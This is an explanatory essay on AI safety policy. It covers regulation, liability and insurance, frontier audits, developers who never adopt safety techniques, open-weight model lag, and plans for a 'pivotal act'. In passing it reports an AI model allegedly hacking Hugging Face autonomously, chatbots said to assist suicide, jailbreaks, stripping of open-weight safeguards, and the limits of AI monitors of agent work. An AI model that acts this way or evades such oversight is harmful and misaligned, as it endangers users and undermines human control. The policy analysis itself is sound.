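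- If the law requires 14,400, worth 120, the firm adds nothing, and the product is safer.

So an upstream rule has to be strong to improve the product, since a weak one only changes who pays. Tsoy warns that too strict a rule may drive the upstream developer out of the market.

Under these models, rules work better when they bind the developer of the base model and are strict enough to require new work. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI apply to that developer, as do California's. But Duball notes that American state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, where the duties are more likely to fall on the companies that adapt and sell base models.

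### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it helps the leading companies. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, compared AI executives who call for rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. In 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", or getting a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. Regulation can favor large companies because compliance takes up a smaller share of their revenue. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half.

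One answer to the objection that safety laws protect large companies is to exempt small ones, as California does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Another is that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Their opposition suggests they did not expect the bill to protect them.

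Exempting small developers makes a law harder to accuse of favoring big ones, but the law then misses any small developer who is reckless. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

The capture argument applies more strongly to the White House agreement than to these laws. The agreement's signatories agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and if Congress later makes those standards compulsory, six very large companies will have written the rules for everyone else. That would be a reason for a public body to write the standards instead, but the companies' standards could still be useful, because a rule can protect both a company's profits and the public.

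Meta and Nvidia both signed, although neither has been friendly to regulation. Meta rejected the EU's code, and in 2025 it set up a political fund to support candidates for state office who favour the AI industry. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the September agreement as "a start". Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, and in 2025 he accused Dario Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. At the White House he said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. The agreement's duties fall on companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so the agreement costs it very little, and far less than a law that slowed down its customers would.

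### Paying for harm

Liability makes a developer pay if somebody is harmed, but leaves it to work out which techniques would prevent the harm most cheaply. The victims have to do the checking, by finding out what happened and proving it in court.

Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Courts can use the reasonable care standard to force a technique on a reluctant industry. In 1928, two American tugboats lost their barges in a gale after missing the storm warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios, but a court held the owners responsible in 1932, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. A developer who left out a cheap and well-tested filter could face the same argument, which gets stronger as more of its rivals install one.

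Eight U.S. state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, developers will have a financial reason to prevent such harm, whether or not they care about it.

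Another suit is a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue the company can't excuse itself by saying that its model acted autonomously. Anthropic has told investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. This uncertainty may make a cautious company more careful, but an optimistic one can assume that it will win in court.

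An insurer can charge a developer now for liability it might face later, with a premium based on its risk. It can also refuse to cover developers that don't use certain safeguards. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. But many insurers would rather avoid AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from a business's general liability cover. Several insurers have asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions.

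Insurers are nervous because one faulty model can hurt all its users at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, they rarely burn on the same day, so premiums from the other houses pay for each fire. But if one bad update costs 10,000 insured businesses $1 million each, their insurers owe $10 billion in total. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another source disputed the figure. That amount would pay for 3% of such a loss.

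Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages for smaller accidents to charge developers in advance for the risk of disasters that would cost more than they could ever pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion is careless in a way that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. The company could pay only $1 billion of that, so it leaves other people with an expected loss of $9.9 million a year. If the same carelessness has a 5% chance each year of causing a small accident, a court could add $198 million to the damages for that accident. This would raise the company's expected costs by $9.9 million a year (5% of $198 million), so it would face the whole cost of the risk.

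Getting a court to do this would be difficult. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to less than $50 million if the small accident did $5 million of harm. And a dangerous AI might cause a disaster without causing a small accident first.

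Governments can also make an industry pool its risks. American law requires the owners of nuclear reactors to buy insurance and to share the cost of an accident at any reactor, up to about $16 billion in total. In return, it limits their liability. Each owner therefore has a reason to worry about the others' carelessness. A similar pool for AI would give careful developers a financial interest in restraining a reckless one. But the pool would be worthless after human extinction, so governments have to act beforehand to prevent the worst dangers.

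### What an audit can establish

All these methods depend on somebody finding out what a developer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to a company's confidential information check its safety claims, much as accountants check its finances. These experts would examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and the models it uses only internally, because a test of a single product can miss dangers elsewhere.

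How much an audit can prove depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, the best that auditors currently do, they rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives them more access to secret information and a view of the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
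- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

An audit today can therefore catch a careless developer's mistakes, or show that a promised safeguard doesn't exist. It is much less reliable against a developer that tries to deceive the auditor, and we would expect deception from a developer that was forced to accept an audit.

The results also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. And the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Arthur Andersen approved its accounts while earning more from it for consulting than for auditing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and a public body that supervises them and can withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations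 that assess or insure AI companies and would gain business from its proposals, but the problems they describe with the present system are real.

AI agents now do much of the checking inside frontier AI companies, which complicates an auditor's job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's figures to show how little of the agents' work people see. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of that work each week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50, or roughly one in a million of all records. An auditor who wants to know whether the controls work must therefore judge the AI monitors themselves, because staff see too little for their account to be enough.

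Companies also choose what to disclose about this handover of work to AI and how to measure it, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Pistillo and colleagues, who work for the evaluation group Apollo Research, propose that an American standards body define common measures. Developers would report how much review and decision-making they have passed to AI, either directly to the government or in the safety reports that state laws require. This duty would be easy to comply with and would give regulators earlier warning, but it would not by itself keep people in charge of any of that work.

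Even an honest and thorough audit protects people only if someone acts on it. Under the White House agreement, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from, so a company that refused would lose its public contracts.

### Developers whom the rules do not reach

A country can enforce its rules most easily against companies that want to do business there. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, and for a company that earns a fifth of its revenue there, leaving would usually cost more than complying. A developer with no European customers or staff has much less to fear. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing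 Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its open-weight models remained available.

China's rules have the opposite gap. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that don't offer any there. A company can therefore put strict controls on its chatbot in China and release a model abroad without the same controls.

Most small developers fall below the computing thresholds. Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip per hour, and anyone who spends much less is exempt from California's law on frontier models. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 in 2024, which also put it below the EU's threshold for the strictest duties. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes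 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years and fall below both thresholds. EU regulators can still apply those duties to a smaller model if they notice it and judge it dangerous enough.

People who alter somebody else's model are even harder to cover. Under the EU's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who does it may also be anonymous, in which case a regulator can't fine them. The regulator can order a website to take the altered model down, but it can't recover copies people have already made.

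Rules can still indirectly affect people the law does not reach, because those people depend on larger companies that it does reach. A government can require the developer of an open-weight model to test how dangerous the model becomes when its safeguards are removed, and to withhold it if it becomes too dangerous. This requirement comes too late for models that have already been released.

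## The danger that remains when a few developers never adopt

Lower costs, persuasion, defaults and laws can each lead some developers to adopt safety techniques, but a person who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards in private can escape all of them. The strength of Wei Dai's objection therefore depends on how much harm the holdouts can do.

Suppose ten developers each have a powerful AI. A developer who uses a certain safety technique has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one who doesn't has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

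1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₁₀)

where each *p* is one developer's risk. If all ten use the technique, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With one holdout it is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.8, or 26.9%.

| Holdouts | Independent risks | Independent risks, but defences cut each holdout's risk to 5% | Fully linked risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 9.6% | 1% |
| One | 26.9% | 13.2% | 20% |
| Three | 52.3% | 20.1% | 20% |
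| All ten | 89.3% | – | 20% |

One holdout nearly triples the danger. Most of the increase disappears if other people can delay the holdout or defend against its system well enough to cut its risk to 5%. (The last row has no such figure because no careful developer is left to help with the defence.)

Real risks are not independent, because developers use similar methods and often build on the same base models. The last column shows the opposite extreme from independence, in which a single shared flaw would cause every disaster, so the total danger equals that of the riskiest developer. In that case, a lone holdout accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points of total danger.

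The calculation also treats each developer's risk as fixed, but a reckless rival can push careful developers to take more risks. It gives every holdout the same 20% risk, although one with a weak model may be almost harmless. And it leaves out how risk accumulates over time. If the percentages are annual, even ten careful developers together have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years.

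### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did not help to provide it. They had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities:

- The smallest contribution determines a weakest-link good. If each household on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.
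- The largest contribution determines a best-shot good. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everybody can use the best one.

Hirshleifer showed that people tend to neglect weakest-link goods less than the traditional theory predicts, and best-shot goods more. An islander who neglects his part of the wall gets flooded too, however well the neighbours build, whereas a laboratory can leave the vaccine to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

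AI safety is a weakest-link good if one unsafe system can ruin everyone. In the example with independent risks, the first developer to adopt the technique raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10.7% to 13.3%, while the last raises it from 73.1% to 90.4%. The ten selfish people who run a company in the earlier example each value their own life at $1 billion. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, they should be willing to pay about $255 million for the technique if no one else has it, and $1.7 billion if everyone else does. So adoption can encourage more adoption, even among indifferent developers.

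This works only if every developer wants to avoid the catastrophe and believes it could happen. A developer who wants the catastrophe, or doesn't believe it could happen, won't take the precautions, which leaves a gap in everyone's protection. The others then have less reason to keep up their own precautions.

If safe systems can contain unsafe ones, AI safety is closer to a best-shot good, and a few capable defenders could protect everybody. Sotala relied on this possibility when he replied to Yudkowsky that a slow takeoff would leave people time to restrain dangerous systems. But Hirshleifer's result suggests that companies will then wait for one another to pay for the defence.

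Many dangers involve both best-shot and weakest-link tasks. Finding a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot task because one good team can find it for everyone. Installing the fix is a weakest-link task for any network that an attacker can enter through a single unpatched computer.

### When well-meaning developers disagree

A holdout may care as much about humanity as anyone else but misjudge what is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several people who can each take an action that affects everybody, and who each want to take it only if it would do more good than harm. If it would do harm, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

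For example, suppose several companies have equally dangerous models and each considers publishing the weights. Publication has a true value of −1, and each company's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The most optimistic company decides the outcome for everybody, so the risk grows with the number of companies even though the average company judges correctly. A single company has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. With four companies, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

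Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport. Many other people could have done so, and Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They can discuss the decision, or leave it to an institution or the group. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate a value above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate a value above 1. These remedies work for developers who care about the common good, but give an indifferent developer no reason to wait.

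The same arithmetic applies when everybody has to take part. If a treaty limiting AI needs all ten governments to sign, one that wrongly thinks the treaty harmful can block it. Agreements are therefore harder to block if they can take effect without every signature, though such an agreement doesn't bind the governments that refuse to sign.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent. Such people have done a lot of good, and a society that waited for everyone to agree would lose many useful inventions. But Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem with acting alone is worse when nobody can undo the action. A company that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but it can't take back a model it has published.

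### How far behind the followers are

A dangerous AI system is easier to contain if careful people already have a system at least as capable when it arrives. Researchers estimate the length of this head start by taking a new open-weight model and finding when a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, first performed as well.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. In May, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at about three months in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison on 3 December and put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

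The gap is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the model matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so followers seem to be catching up in hacking even though the overall gap has grown slightly.

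Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the gap that Epoch AI puts at four months could be nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are. All these estimates also leave out models that the leading companies have built but not yet released, so their real lead is longer.

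Followers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two copies of a base model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained by large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, while the copy trained on examples produced by R1 solved 73%. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

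A developer who uses distillation to copy a model's abilities doesn't have to copy its refusals, because it chooses which outputs to train on. But distillation makes followers dependent on the leaders. If the leaders paused, developers who rely on copying would catch up and then find it harder to advance. Most of the race models omit this slowdown.

Developers close behind the leaders have been much less careful. The safety organisation SaferAI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the test. Closed models are also vulnerable. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks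 that worked generally on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But the developers of closed models can at least fix the models their customers use.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to improve the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the model trailed the leaders by six or seven months, so the delay adds less than a tenth to that gap.

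### Whether defenders use the time

Mozilla used its head start to find and fix security flaws in its web browser, Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that its developers fixed 22 flaws found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then 271 found with an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 they fixed 423 security flaws in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

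Maintainers of other software may find it harder to keep up. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI abilities abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and the fix protects only the users who install it.

Releasing a security patch can temporarily increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, without the source code.

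By October a follower's model could do something similar. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is relatively easy to defend because it has its own security team and automatic updates, so a hospital with old equipment will be much more exposed.

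Open-weight models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The 2026 evidence supports both views. Well-staffed defenders gain a lot from a few months' warning, but many others will still be vulnerable when the followers catch up.

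Software is also unusually easy to repair. A few months' warning of an engineered disease would help much less, because testing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating a browser.

### Stopping every holdout or preparing for them

If defenders can't get ready in time, the alternative is to prevent every dangerous attempt. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. A few people would want to destroy a city, and ordinary policing would not catch all of them. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce something comparable, and that civilisation will then almost certainly suffer devastation unless it gets much better at preventive policing and global government.

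Even if very few people would cause a catastrophe, the overall risk can be high when many have the means. If 10,000 people run a dangerous model without safeguards, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. To lower that to 1%, the authorities would have to stop 99% of the attempts. Bostrom thought this might require watching everybody all the time. He acknowledged that a tyrant could use such a system, and he did not claim to have shown that his vulnerable world hypothesis was true.

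*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap, simple procedure that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on what people have done to protect themselves. A disease may devastate one population and hardly affect another that is immune. But there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence can stop. Nielsen's extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth. He considers this implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines. If a dominant recipe exists, having a better AI doesn't help careful developers, who can only try to keep people from discovering or using the recipe.

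Nielsen also points out that an AI that obeys its user perfectly is still dangerous if the user belongs to a doomsday cult. The 1% risk in the example above should therefore not apply to a hostile developer who adopts a technique for making AI obedient. The technique may make such a developer more dangerous.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose building policy around restricting access to powerful AI. They argue that governments can't keep it in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They say enforcement would have to become increasingly oppressive to stay effective.

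Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction creates new weaknesses. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on secrecy will be unprepared when somebody leaks a model. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Governments would strengthen defences at the steps an attack depends on, for example by controlling dangerous biological materials, which also protects against terrorists who don't use AI.

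Most of their proposals would help whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. But they also favour open-weight releases and competing regulators, and they admit that these would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend both cautiously and are ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against misuse that defenders can foresee, and the Firefox repairs support it. The case depends on people keeping control of AI and on its effects spreading slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and expect large economic changes to take decades. If they are wrong about this, open releases could do irreversible harm before anyone changed course. Casper and Mindermann take a middle position. They made resilience a separate research priority in 2026 because efforts to prevent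 harm were showing gaps, but they want developers to keep trying to prevent it.

### A leader that stops everyone else

The Singularity Institute's plan in 2013 did not need other developers to cooperate, because a Friendly AI that became much more capable quickly could stop them. Yudkowsky later called such a decisive step a "pivotal act". His example, which he didn't offer as the best choice, was for an AI to destroy every advanced computer chip outside its owner's control. AI safety would then be a pure best-shot good, since one safe developer would be enough.

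The plan requires a lead long enough to build a powerful system, establish that it is safe and then use it, and a few months is not long for that. Controls built into chips could give a government a gentler way to stop other developers, but they would not stop developers who already have enough unrestricted chips.

Even a sufficient lead would not make the plan safe. Among several companies that could act, the first to do so may be the one that most overestimates the safety of its own AI, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A company that succeeded would also hold more power than any government in history, and nobody could remove it.

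A plan to stop all rivals by force can do harm even if nobody carries it out. Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a company with such a plan gives its rivals good reason to race, hide their work and refuse to cooperate. Rival states may respond with force of their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that rivals would sabotage the data centres of a country that seemed close to dominance through AI. They thought the threat of sabotage might deter attempts at dominance, but it could equally start a war if one side misjudged the other's progress. An agreement between several countries to enforce the same limits would be less dangerous, though it would take much longer to arrange.

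### Whether partial safety makes the failure worse

So far it has seemed obvious that nine careful developers are better than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, challenge this by comparing AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The climber is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall. A friend should refuse, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her. The argument for AI has four premises:

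1. A safety failure will happen. The authors suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to clean surgical instruments or locked doors, because they don't help anyone build something more dangerous.

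The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the damage grows. Suppose that an AI without a safety technique fails early and kills 10,000 people, while one with the technique may fail later and kill a million. The technique reduces the expected number of deaths only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the failure for good. If the later failure would kill 20,000 people instead, a chance above 50% is enough.

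Cappelen and colleagues dispute the optimists' hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and that each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. AI could also help with safety, but if its powers to protect and to harm grow together, they will sometimes fall out of balance, and later imbalances will be worse.

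Others reply that it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. The paper describes a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as large, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that one should save the village if the other attacks will happen regardless. They doubt that AI disasters are independent in this way, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and because an AI with a good safety record attracts money that speeds up development of the next AI.

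People might also learn from one failure how to avoid the next. The paper answers that the argument applies again to each new attempt, and that institutions may absorb the lessons too slowly. This answer is less convincing, because aviation became much safer largely through crash investigations. But learning this way requires a first failure that leaves people able to investigate it.

Holdouts weaken the third premise. In the example with one holdout and nine careful developers, the holdout accounts for more than two-thirds of the total risk, so it will probably have the first serious failure. The careful developers' techniques barely delay that failure, but may still let those developers build stronger systems in the meantime, as Wei Dai fears will happen when companies solve only the problems their leaders can see.

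The remaining reply is to reduce the damage instead of preventing the failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this is usually even harder, because anyone can cause damage that nobody can easily undo. But they make an exception for measures that do both, like handles fixed to a cliff, which make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Repairing software is such a measure. It limits what a holdout's AI can break into, even if the holdout has adopted no safety techniques, and does harm only if developers treat it as a reason to develop AI faster.
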